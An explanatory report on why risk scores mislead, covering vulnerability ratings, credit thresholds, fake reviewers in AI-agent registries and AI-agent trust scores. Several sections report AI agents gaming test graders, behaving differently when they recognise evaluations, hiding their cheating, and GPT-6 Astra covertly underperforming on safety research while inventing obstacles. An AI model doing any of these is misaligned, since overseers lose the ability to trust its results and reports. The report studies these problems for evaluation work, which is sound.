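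People who find flaws have reasons to push severity scores up. Many companies pay bug bounties, rewards for reporting flaws, and often pay more for more severe ones. Finding a critical flaw also brings publicity, which can bring clients. The finder usually only suggests a score, but whoever issues the official one may know little about the flaw beyond what the finder reported.

Inflated ratings can burden people who had no part in them. Fedor Indutny maintains node-ip, a small free tool that many programs use to interpret internet addresses. In rare cases it mistook a private address for a public one. The resulting CVE got a score of 9.8, and users whose security software had picked up the warning kept asking him about it. In June 2024 Indutny, who doubted that the bug was a vulnerability, made the project read-only. GitHub, which hosts the project, then lowered the rating in its own database.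 As in the curl dispute, the maintainer had an interest in a low rating, and nobody has shown that the person who reported the bug exaggerated on purpose.

A vendor that grades flaws in its own product has reasons to rate them low, since customers complain less, engineers get more time, and a bounty may cost less. In 2020 the researcher Oskars Vegeris reported that a single message in Microsoft Teams could run an attacker's code on the recipient's computer without a click, and could then spread to others. Microsoft's bounty programme classed the flaw as "Important, Spoofing", which Vegeris said was one of the lowest ratings available. Neither side was neutral, because Vegeris stood to earn more from a high rating and Microsoft stood to pay less for a low one.

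In 2007 the company Core Security told the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a flaw in how it handled network traffic. The developers fixed the flaw but labelled the fix a matter of reliability. Core then wrote a program that used the flaw to take control of a machine, and the developers relabelled it a security fix. They had boasted on OpenBSD's website of only one remotely exploitable hole in the standard installation in more than ten years, and they had to change the number to two. They may have believed their first label, but that boast gave them an obvious reason not to look hard for evidence against it.

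Cases like these show that the incentives exist but don't measure how much they shift the average score. In 2023 the security company VulnCheck reported that almost 25,000 flaws in the NVD had two scores, one from the NVD's staff and one from the vendor or another outside organization, and that the scores differed for more than half of them. Biased vendors could produce that result, but so could honest raters. Wunder and colleagues found that experienced raters often disagree about the same flaw. The NVD also assumes the worst when it lacks information, which would make its scores higher than an honest vendor's. A better test would have experts score flaws without knowing who made the product. Comparing NVD and vendor scores is also harder now, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when a vendor has provided one.

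Agent scores face the same conflict of interest, since the company running an agent has the best records of what it does and the most to gain from a good rating. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each claim with its source. A bank's own account of its agent is "asserted", a test in the bank's own systems is "validated", and the same test run by an independent assessor is "verified". The labels don't stop a bank from overrating its agent, but they let a counterparty discount claims that nobody else has checked.

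### The users: the line at 620

Lenders can undermine a score without changing it. From the mid-1990s, guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac treated a FICO score of 620 as a warning line for mortgages, and much of the industry adopted it as a rule of thumb. Nothing about borrowers changes at that point, so someone with a score of 621 should be only very slightly less likely to default than someone with 619.

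Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found the opposite among certain loans. Their 2010 paper *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* studied US subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2006 that lenders had securitized, meaning bundled together and sold to investors. It concentrated on "low-documentation" loans, for which borrowers gave little proof of income or assets. A careful lender has to make up for the missing proof with questions, phone calls and judgement, none of which investors see when they buy the loan.

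The researchers compared loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. Because the borrowers were nearly identical on paper, any sudden jump at 620 probably came from how lenders treated them. The number of low-documentation loans roughly doubled at that score. The loans just above it also defaulted within two years about 10–25% more often than those just below.

They argued that lenders could sell loans above 620 more easily, so they had less reason to find out whether the borrower could really pay. Loans with full documentation gave some support to this. The cutoff for those loans was 600, and the number of loans also jumped there, but defaults did not, possibly because full paperwork already contains most of what matters and a lender who checks less carefully misses less.

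Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman offered a rival explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014). Examining an applicant closely costs a lender about the same at any score, but it is worthwhile only when it is likely to reveal a bad risk. A sensible lender would therefore examine everyone below some score and approve most people above it without a close look, even if it planned to keep every loan. In their account, lenders took 620 as the cutoff from the guidance, and defaults jumped above it because lenders checked those applicants less.

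The two accounts differ on what should happen where a loan's chance of being sold doesn't change at 620. If easier sale caused the careless lending, the jump in defaults should disappear. Bubb and Kaufman found groups of mortgages in which the jump remained. Keys, Seru and Vig replied in 2012 that, for low-documentation subprime loans, crossing 620 did make a sale easier. The 620 evidence alone probably can't settle how much blame securitization deserves for the 2008 financial crisis.

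Both sides accept that lenders checked less above the threshold and that borrowers just above it defaulted more than those just below. These two facts are enough to show that a threshold can reverse the ranking it relies on. On the illustrative scale used earlier, one extra point should cut defaults by about 3%, but the effect of reduced checking was several times larger, in the opposite direction. FICO had not changed its formula, and the borrowers need not have manipulated their scores.

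Whether this counts as gaming depends on which explanation is right. A lender that skips checks because it can pass the loan to an investor who sees only the score is exploiting that investor. A lender that skips checks on loans it will keep is saving its own money. (Choosing the more favourable of two scores, which lenders may also have a chance to do, is a plainer form of gaming.)

A shop could repeat the mistake with agents. If it accepts every agent scoring 700 or more and reviews the rest by hand, the worst orders may come from agents scoring just above 700. Its fraud records would then make the score look faulty near 700, though part of the fault would lie in how the shop used it.

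### Fake reviewers in an agent registry

ERC-8004 shows how quickly gaming can overwhelm a score that is easy to manipulate. It is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate one. The standard went live in January 2026, and HCS-25, one of the proposed trust scores described earlier, uses feedback from these registries as an input.

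For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch until 13 May 2026. They traced who first put money into each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers who shared a funder, in order to find Sybils, which are multiple identities that one person or group controls while posing as separate people.

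| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents that keep some valid feedback | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

After the researchers removed the flagged reviewers' ratings, only about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents still had any feedback. Those reviewers had written 41% of the ratings on Ethereum, but more than 90% on the other two chains.

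A shared funder is evidence of coordination but doesn't prove it, because a company that sets up accounts for its customers could produce the same pattern. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, restates the finding more cautiously, calling the groups "candidate coordinated campaigns". The figure for BNB Smart Chain also rests on only about 45 flagged reviewers. But the largest groups also behaved suspiciously, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores with the same labels.

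Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of this activity looks more like software filling a registry in bulk than like operators buying praise for their own agents, but either way the score would mislead a merchant who read it.

Manipulation is easy partly because reviewers don't have to be customers. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had any record of the kind of payment that would let them hire an agent there. The registry's built-in summary is also a plain average, and most agents have only a few ratings, so one more perfect rating would lift the median agent past 90. If the registry used the median rating instead, an attacker would need to supply about half the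 ratings to control the result.

Moving an agent's score costs very little, even compared with the small sums now at stake. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, 259 times that cost. A credit score is much harder to move this way because most of its data suppliers are lenders with real accounts, and a fake lender would have to get past the credit bureau first.

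A rating given honestly may still end up attached to the wrong operator. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that owners can transfer, and feedback is attached to the identity. Someone who bought a well-rated identity would presumably get its past ratings too, much as someone who pays to be added to a stranger's credit card gets the card's history.

ERC-8004's specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to this kind of attack. Its designers expected outside services to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no service yet rated the reviewers. Registration continued, and by October 2026 blockchain markets had more than 550,000 agent identities, according to Zhang and colleagues. Perhaps few of them belong to working agents. In the May data, between 3% and 15% of registrations, depending on the chain, had a valid file listing at least one service.

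### Agents that cheat on tests

A rater can avoid fake reviews by testing agents itself, as AgentAudit does. The agent itself may then game the test by finding a way to pass without doing what the test is meant to measure.

Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published examples of AI agents cheating on tests, taken from the centre's own records, in an account last updated in December 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. An agent can do this without breaking an explicit rule or intending to deceive anyone. Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer instead of working it out, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task in the intended way.

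| Test | What it covers | Kind of cheating | Share of records where cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security puzzles | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploiting known flaws | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

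The rates are minimums, since some cheating may have escaped notice. Most are too small to change an agent's overall score much, but the 4.8% is more worrying. In those runs, the agent disrupted its target without using the flaw in question, and the grading script counted that as success. An error in one grading script can thus distort one test far more than another.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for them in cybersecurity tests that require agents to break into a simulated system while staying within set limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. A setup error made one model's task impossible, and the model's efforts to get round the problem set off a security alert at AISI.

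More capable models did not cheat more often in those tests. But in earlier work that NIST recounts, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more. Both results can be right, because models facing an impossible task have no honest way to pass. AISI thinks cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not just on the model's raw ability. If so, a rater can't assume that models from different vendors cheat at similar rates.

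A rater cannot depend on asking the agent. When questioned, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read the records behind its published results, which takes time that a rater scoring thousands of agents would not have.

The tests can also have ordinary faults. R&D World reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. An old test that thousands of developers have studied has many such flaws, but replacing it makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

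### Tests that the subject recognizes

Neither credit scores nor vulnerability severity ratings measure a subject that can tell when someone is measuring it. A software flaw has no behaviour to adjust. Borrowers know that credit bureaus are watching, but the bureaus track actual payments, and a payment made on time only to protect a score is still on time.

An agent may notice that a test differs from real work. If it then behaves more carefully, the result mostly describes how it behaves when tested. Suppose an agent mishandles 1% of orders when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. A thousand test orders would give an estimate close to 1%, and a million would probably give one even closer, because more tests reduce random error but don't remove the bias caused by the agent's extra care.

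Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in the cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it, whereas an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, warns that the effect of this ability on test results becomes harder to detect as models become more capable.

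AI models already routinely recognize some tests as tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that in AISI's testing, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and neither would prove that it acted differently. But the figure is high enough that it is hard to assume the model believed the scenarios were real.

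Anthropic's own audit also looked inside the model for signs that suspicion of a test had affected its choices. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how those choices changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to discount the results, or by how much.

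A small experiment gives some idea of how much agents might change their behaviour when told they are being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

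Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of such tasks, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. A trust score based on those tasks would put Fable well ahead, but peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often and that Fable mainly avoids traps it can recognize. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so it is a reason to check for the problem but does not measure it.

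Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. In these long tasks, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them in the other. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

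This doesn't fit well with the Fable result, where mentioning measurement seemed to have a large effect. The mention in that experiment also hinted that behaviour was being measured, so it may have worked more like a stated purpose. The models and tasks also differed. In any case, a rater can't correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the error may raise or lower the score and differs between models.

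Test recognition distorts comparisons between vendors most. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. While that gap lasted, the same test could have measured how Chinese models ordinarily behave and how American models behave when they recognize a test.

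OpenAI could look for a difference between the tests and the service because it runs both. An outside rater usually sees only the tests. The operator holds the records that could reveal a difference, but its score would suffer if anyone found one.

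## When the same score means different things in different settings

A score is context-blind when it assigns one number to something whose risk depends on where or how people use it. For example, a kitchen knife is as sharp in a nursery as in a restaurant. A sharpness rating would be correct in both places, but no one could use it to judge where it is safe to leave the knife lying around.

A score can be context-blind even when every answer behind it is correct, because the missing facts concern the user's own machine, loan or job. A rater can't find those facts by studying the flaw or the borrower more carefully. The NVD's 9.8 for the curl bug was instead inaccurate, because several of the answers behind it were wrong, and the score became reasonable once the staff corrected them.

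### Heartbleed on two machines

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer could check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and the message's length, and the computer at the other end would send the message back. The flawed version of OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, give their length as 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory.

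The exposed memory could include passwords and the secret keys that prove a website's identity. The security expert Bruce Schneier said at the time, "On the scale of 1 to 10, this is an 11." He warned that the attack left no trace, that attackers could repeat it to collect different pieces of memory, and that half a million sites were vulnerable.

Under CVSS version 2 the score was 5.0, or "medium". Version 2 scored harm to the whole computer, so a weakness in a single application would typically count as "partial" harm, as NIST (2014) explained that July. This may be fair for a minor program, but it understates the danger when the machine's main purpose is to run that application, as on a web server. If the raters had called the loss of confidentiality "complete" and changed nothing else, the score would have been 7.8.

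Version 3 lets a rater answer "high" when an attacker gets only some of the data but the loss is serious, as with a secret key. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue, lists the vulnerability at 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 ("high") under version 3.

Suppose a company runs the flawed software on two machines. One is a public server where customers log in, and the other is a test server on an internal network with no internet connection. An attack on the login server could expose thousands of passwords. To reach the test server, an attacker would first have to break into the company, and would then find only made-up data.

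Both machines get the same base score, whichever version the company uses. Raising it from 5.0 to 7.5 made it more suitable for the login server and less suitable for the test server. A better method fixed an inaccuracy in the 5.0, but no single number could have been right for both machines. NVD's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* includes a note that readers should consider what kind of data they are protecting. This is good advice, but software that reads only the score will miss it.

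### Adjusting the score for local conditions

The environmental metrics in CVSS are meant to solve this problem. In version 3.1, an organization can rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on a particular machine, and the scoring formula multiplies each kind of loss by 0.5 (low), 1 (medium) or 1.5 (high). The organization can also replace any of the rater's original answers with one that fits the machine, for example if a firewall keeps outsiders away.

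For Heartbleed, only confidentiality is at stake, so the calculation is short:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 × importance of confidentiality

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85

| | Login server | Test server |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of confidentiality | High (1.5) | Low (0.5) |
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Adjacent network (0.62) |
| Impact | 5.39 | 1.80 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
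| **Environmental score** | **9.3 (critical)** | **4.7 (medium)** |

The same flaw now has two scores nearly five points apart, both far from the base score of 7.5. The company would sensibly fix the login server first.

Somebody has to supply the answers. A company with 5,000 machines needs an up-to-date list of them, a record of which ones outsiders can reach, and a judgment about how much each one matters. It can reuse most of those answers from one flaw to the next, but machines move, firewalls change, and a test server may end up holding real customer data without anyone updating the list.

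Good figures on how many organizations do this work are scarce, but indirect evidence suggests that most don't. Most users look only at the published score, according to FedTech, and that score normally leaves out the environmental part. In 2019, CISA issued *BOD 19-02*, a directive that made federal agencies fix severe flaws by set deadlines. CISA conceded in the accompanying guidance that base scores alone were not enough to decide what to fix first, and it encouraged agencies to apply environmental scoring "where capable and practical". But the deadlines depended on the severity rating in the NVD, so an agency could comply fully without calculating an environmental score.

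In response, CVSS version 4.0 changed the labels. A score without local or threat information is now called CVSS-B, for "base", and one with both is called CVSS-BTE. The labels show readers what information is missing, but adding it takes as much work as before.

### A decision tree in place of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numeric score. Jonathan Spring and others at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute introduced it in 2019, a year after their critique of the CVSS formula. An organization answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw and follows the matching branches to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or leaving it until scheduled maintenance.

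"Stakeholder-specific" means that different organizations use different decision trees. A software company has to decide how urgently to write a fix, while a hospital has to decide how urgently to install it, and perhaps whether it can switch off a machine that patients need. The same flaw can be urgent for only one of them.

SSVC avoids the arithmetic that Spring and his colleagues objected to in CVSS, because nobody adds or multiplies the answers. It also makes disagreements easier to locate. A manager who thinks a certain combination of answers deserves a faster response can ask to change that branch without affecting the others, whereas changing one weight in a formula changes thousands of scores.

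One drawback of the tree is that it assigns many flaws the same action without ranking them. People also have to choose the action for each branch by judgement, and may choose badly. Four yes-or-no questions produce 16 combinations, which fit on a page, but ten produce 1,024, which nobody would check by hand. A usable tree has to leave out most of the context, so its designers need to pick the few questions that matter most.

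### The directive of June 2026

CISA picked four. Its binding operational directive *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, requires US civilian agencies to set their patching deadlines with an SSVC tree. Spring is now a senior technical adviser at CISA and helped explain the directive to the public.

The questions are:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
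- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit the flaw?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CISA publishes its own answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so each agency answers only the one about exposure. This resembles NIAC's original plan for the environmental metrics, but an agency now answers yes or no for each machine instead of choosing values for a formula.

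CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. They are easier to read with exposed and unexposed machines side by side:

| In the KEV catalogue? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if publicly exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next system upgrade |
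| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of that machine, which could be years away. In a forensic check, the agency looks for signs that an attacker got in before the fix, since patching doesn't remove an intruder.

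Exposure changes the deadline in six of the eight rows. Its effect is largest for flaws that no one is known to have exploited but that would be easy to exploit on a large scale. An agency has three days to fix such a flaw on a public machine if the flaw gives an attacker total control, and 60 days otherwise.

The deadline depends on which risk factors are present as well as how many. A flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control has a 60-day deadline if it isn't in the catalogue and the machine isn't exposed. A flaw in the catalogue on an exposed machine has a 14-day deadline, even if attackers can't exploit it automatically and would gain only partial control. Both flaws have two of the four risk factors, but CISA gives more weight to evidence of real attacks.

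The deadlines also change with a machine's circumstances. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that taking a machine off the internet can lengthen its deadline. This is a legitimate way for an agency to gain time, because strangers can no longer reach the machine.

### The severity deadlines it replaced

BOD 26-04 revoked BOD 19-02, a 2019 directive that gave agencies 15 days to fix "critical" flaws and 30 days to fix "high" ones, counted from when CISA's scanners first detected the flaw. BOD 19-02 had replaced a 2015 order that allowed 30 days for critical flaws. With BOD 19-02 revoked, agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026).

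The old directive accounted for context in one way: it covered only machines that outsiders could reach over the internet. But it treated all those machines alike, and left flaws on other machines to each agency's own policy.

The rules for a flaw like Heartbleed have changed a lot since 2019, when CISA's reports used CVSS version 2, according to SecurityWeek. Heartbleed's score of 5.0 would have meant no deadline for fixing it. From 2022, CISA used version 3.1 where a score was available. CISA's assessment of Heartbleed, which GCVE (2014) reproduces, is that attackers are actively exploiting it and can automate the attack, but that it gives them only partial control.

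| Rule | Login server | Test server |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 19-02, version 2 score (5.0) | No deadline | Not covered |
| BOD 19-02, version 3 score (7.5) | 30 days | Not covered |
| BOD 26-04, before the flaw enters the KEV catalogue | 14 days | 60 days |
| BOD 26-04, once it is in the catalogue | 3 days | 14 days |

A separate directive, BOD 22-01, already set deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue. CISA added Heartbleed in May 2022, eight years after its discovery, and gave agencies three weeks to fix it on both public and isolated machines. BOD 26-04 replaced this directive too, and shortened the deadline to three days for the login server and two weeks for the test server.

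Raters using a decision tree can still disagree about the answers. In this example, they could disagree about whether Heartbleed gives attackers "partial" or "total" control. The definition of "total" includes attacks that reveal all the information on a system. Heartbleed reveals only pieces of memory, so "partial" is defensible, but Schneier advised site owners to assume that attackers had taken everything. If CISA had answered "total", both servers would have had the same three-day deadline and forensic check.

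### What the four questions leave out

The table's deadlines don't depend on what a machine does, so a public server that displays office opening hours and one that stores tax records get the same deadline for the same flaw. The environmental metrics would distinguish them, but using them takes more work. Sunil Gottumukkala has a commercial interest here because he runs a company that sells patching software, but his objection is fair. He told Mascellino that knowing whether attackers use a flaw is only half the job, and the other half is knowing "whether it matters in your environment."

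The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) adds that the information on automation and control may be incomplete or hard for an agency to verify. It also notes that the directive gives no special treatment to flaws that attackers are already using but CISA hasn't yet catalogued, and doesn't cover flaws without a patch. In the Heartbleed example, the login server would have had a 14-day deadline until CISA updated its catalogue, although attackers could have been reading the server's memory the whole time.

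Whether agencies can meet the deadlines is also uncertain. CISA examined the flaws at one large agency and found that 1% fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If other agencies are similar, they could respond much faster to the worst flaws and still have less to do. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

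Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines in every case, so there are no results yet. Agencies may miss the new deadlines, which would limit the benefit of matching deadlines to risk. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed a deadline in an earlier directive on cloud security, and that CISA has no power to compel them.

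### Credit scores and thin files

Credit scores have a related weakness even when lenders use them for their intended purpose. Two applicants can have the same score for very different reasons. One may have 20 years of payments on a dozen accounts, with a few lapses. The other may have a thin file, meaning few accounts or a short history, with little evidence of whether they are likely to repay.

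Suppose 1,000 people have thin files that look the same. Half have a 2% chance of default and half have a 10% chance, but the model can't tell which are which. It gives everyone a score that reflects the average risk, 6%. On the illustrative scale used earlier:

| Borrower | Chance of default | Score with a full file | Score with a thin file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 614 | 581 |
| Risky | 10% | 565 | 581 |

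The score of 581 is correct on average, since about 60 of the 1,000 borrowers will default. But because their files are thin, lenders can't tell the careful borrowers from the risky ones. A strict lender with a cut-off of 600 would refuse all 1,000, including 500 careful borrowers it would have accepted if it had known more. A more generous lender with a cut-off of 570 would accept all 1,000, including 500 risky borrowers it would have refused with fuller files.

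In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used credit scores in the US mortgage market predict default roughly 5–10% less precisely for minority borrowers and low-income borrowers, mainly because these borrowers' files contain less useful information. The design of the scoring model mattered much less, so a better formula using the same files would fix little of the problem.

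Blattner and Nelson also estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals between disadvantaged groups and others. Nobody can directly observe how lenders would behave with better information, so this figure depends on a model and is less certain than the finding about precision.

The study helps explain why people can disagree about whether credit scores are fair. A score can predict the right average default rate for every group, and so pass a bias test like the Federal Reserve's in 2007, but still be much worse at separating good risks from bad ones in some groups than in others.

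A new agent has very little history to score. AGTP-TRUST, the proposed format for agent scores, has raters start new agents near 0.5, so a merchant could see 0.55 both for an agent with three days of history and for one with a long, mediocre record. The merchant should treat them differently. It could give the new agent a small order to learn more about it, which would be pointless with an agent whose record is already clear. To tell the two apart, the merchant needs the score to be published with the amount of evidence behind it.

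### Credit data in hiring and insurance

People also use credit data for decisions other than lending. US employers can look at a job applicant's credit report if the applicant agrees. The credit bureaus give employers the report without a score, so an employer hiring a bookkeeper has to decide what to infer from an applicant's old unpaid bill.

The evidence that credit reports predict job performance well is weak. In 2010 a TransUnion official told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a statistical link between credit reports and either job performance or fraud. People also often fall behind on bills because they have lost a job, and an employer who rejects them for those missed payments keeps them out of work longer.

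Several states have restricted employers' use of credit checks, which let economists study what happens without them. Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag's *No More Credit Score* (2016) found that employment rose in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers also began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers did relatively worse. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson's *Deleting a Signal* found that the bans lowered Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by about three percentage points. Black workers hired after the bans were also more likely to lose their new jobs.

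Bartik and Nelson attribute this to employers falling back on interviews and other methods, which were less accurate for Black applicants than for white ones. If so, credit reports did contain something useful about applicants, even though no bureau had shown it. Removing a poor measure can make decisions worse if its replacement is even poorer. These studies can't settle whether employers should use credit reports at all.

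Car insurers have a stronger case for using credit scores, because they adapted the scores first. A credit-based insurance score comes from the same files as a lending score, but its designers fit the model to insurance claims instead of missed payments. The FTC found in 2007 that these scores predict how many claims drivers make and how much the claims cost. It also found that most of this predictive power didn't come from the scores acting as a proxy for race. One FTC commissioner dissented, partly because insurers had supplied the data.

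Car insurers' use of credit information is also disputed, even where it predicts claims. Consumer Reports found in 2015 that single drivers in Florida with clean records and poor credit paid $1,552 a year more, on average, than similar drivers with excellent credit and a drunk driving conviction. Even if that difference matches the average cost of claims, it may strike most people as wrong. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit information to set prices.

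Insurers had claims records, so they could check whether credit data predicted claims and reweight it for insurance. Most employers have no comparable records linking credit reports to later job performance, and have assumed that people who are careful with their bills are also careful at work. A merchant who uses an agent's score from a coding marketplace to approve purchases likewise assumes, without records to check, that the score predicts how well the agent handles purchases.

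### When the purpose of the work changes

Heartbleed behaved the same way on both servers, and only the consequences differed. An AI agent's setting can change its behaviour as well as the consequences.

OpenAI reported a clear case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026. Staff had noticed its GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles while helping with some safety research. To test this, they gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was safety research, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work.

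The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, which included teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

A rater who tested GPT-6 Astra only on capabilities research would have overestimated its output on safety research by about 60%. The rater could also have ranked it wrongly against other models. A hypothetical rival that completed 13% of the items under either description would rank below GPT-6 Astra on capabilities research but above it on safety research. Applying the same correction to every model wouldn't work, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no gap.

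The result shows that an agent's performance can depend on what it thinks the work is for. It comes from one company's tests of one model on a narrow kind of work, so it isn't enough to conclude that a shopping agent buys headphones less carefully for some customers than for others. But an agent with an excellent record on household shopping could have doubts about orders for a tobacco company, and no one could tell from its score.

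OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour. Any rater hoping to learn from results in the new setting may have the same problem, since an agent that quietly does worse work prompts few complaints. This is harder to notice than a missed loan payment, because a research agent that gives up on a good idea looks much like one that never had it.

### Agents in teams

A trust score that an AI agent earns working alone may not hold when it works in a team. *Aligning AI Teams*, which Srinivasan and colleagues published on 13 November 2026, examined why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for what happens when people don't help in an emergency because they expect someone else to. Agents in teams checked less, and when they noticed a problem, they more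 often ignored it or passed it on.

This undermines the natural assumption that several well-rated agents are safer than one. Suppose an agent working alone catches 90% of faulty orders. If three such agents each checked every order independently, they would all miss a fault only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if each agent caught only 45% when working with others, all three would miss 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%, which is worse than the 10% a single agent would miss. These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't establish how far checking falls in general, but they illustrate how halving each agent's catch rate can make three agents less reliable than one.

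Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a list of safety requirements. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticize each other's work didn't reliably help. So the same agents acted more or less safely depending on how their team was organized.

A merchant dealing with a team of agents usually sees only the one that places the order. That agent might have a score of 0.9 from working alone, while a second agent chose the product and a third was supposed to check the address. The merchant would need a score for the whole team as it is actually arranged, and that score could become outdated if the team replaced a member or changed who is in charge of safety. Credentials limited to a stated task and setting would at least make such mismatches visible. For example, an agent rated as a safety lead has shown that it checks carefully when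 checking is its job, but a company that uses it as one of ten ordinary members has little evidence of how it will behave.

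## How a score becomes hard to replace

A score becomes entrenched, or hard to replace, when laws, contracts or computer systems require it. A company may still have to use the score after discovering that it is poor, whether or not a better one exists.

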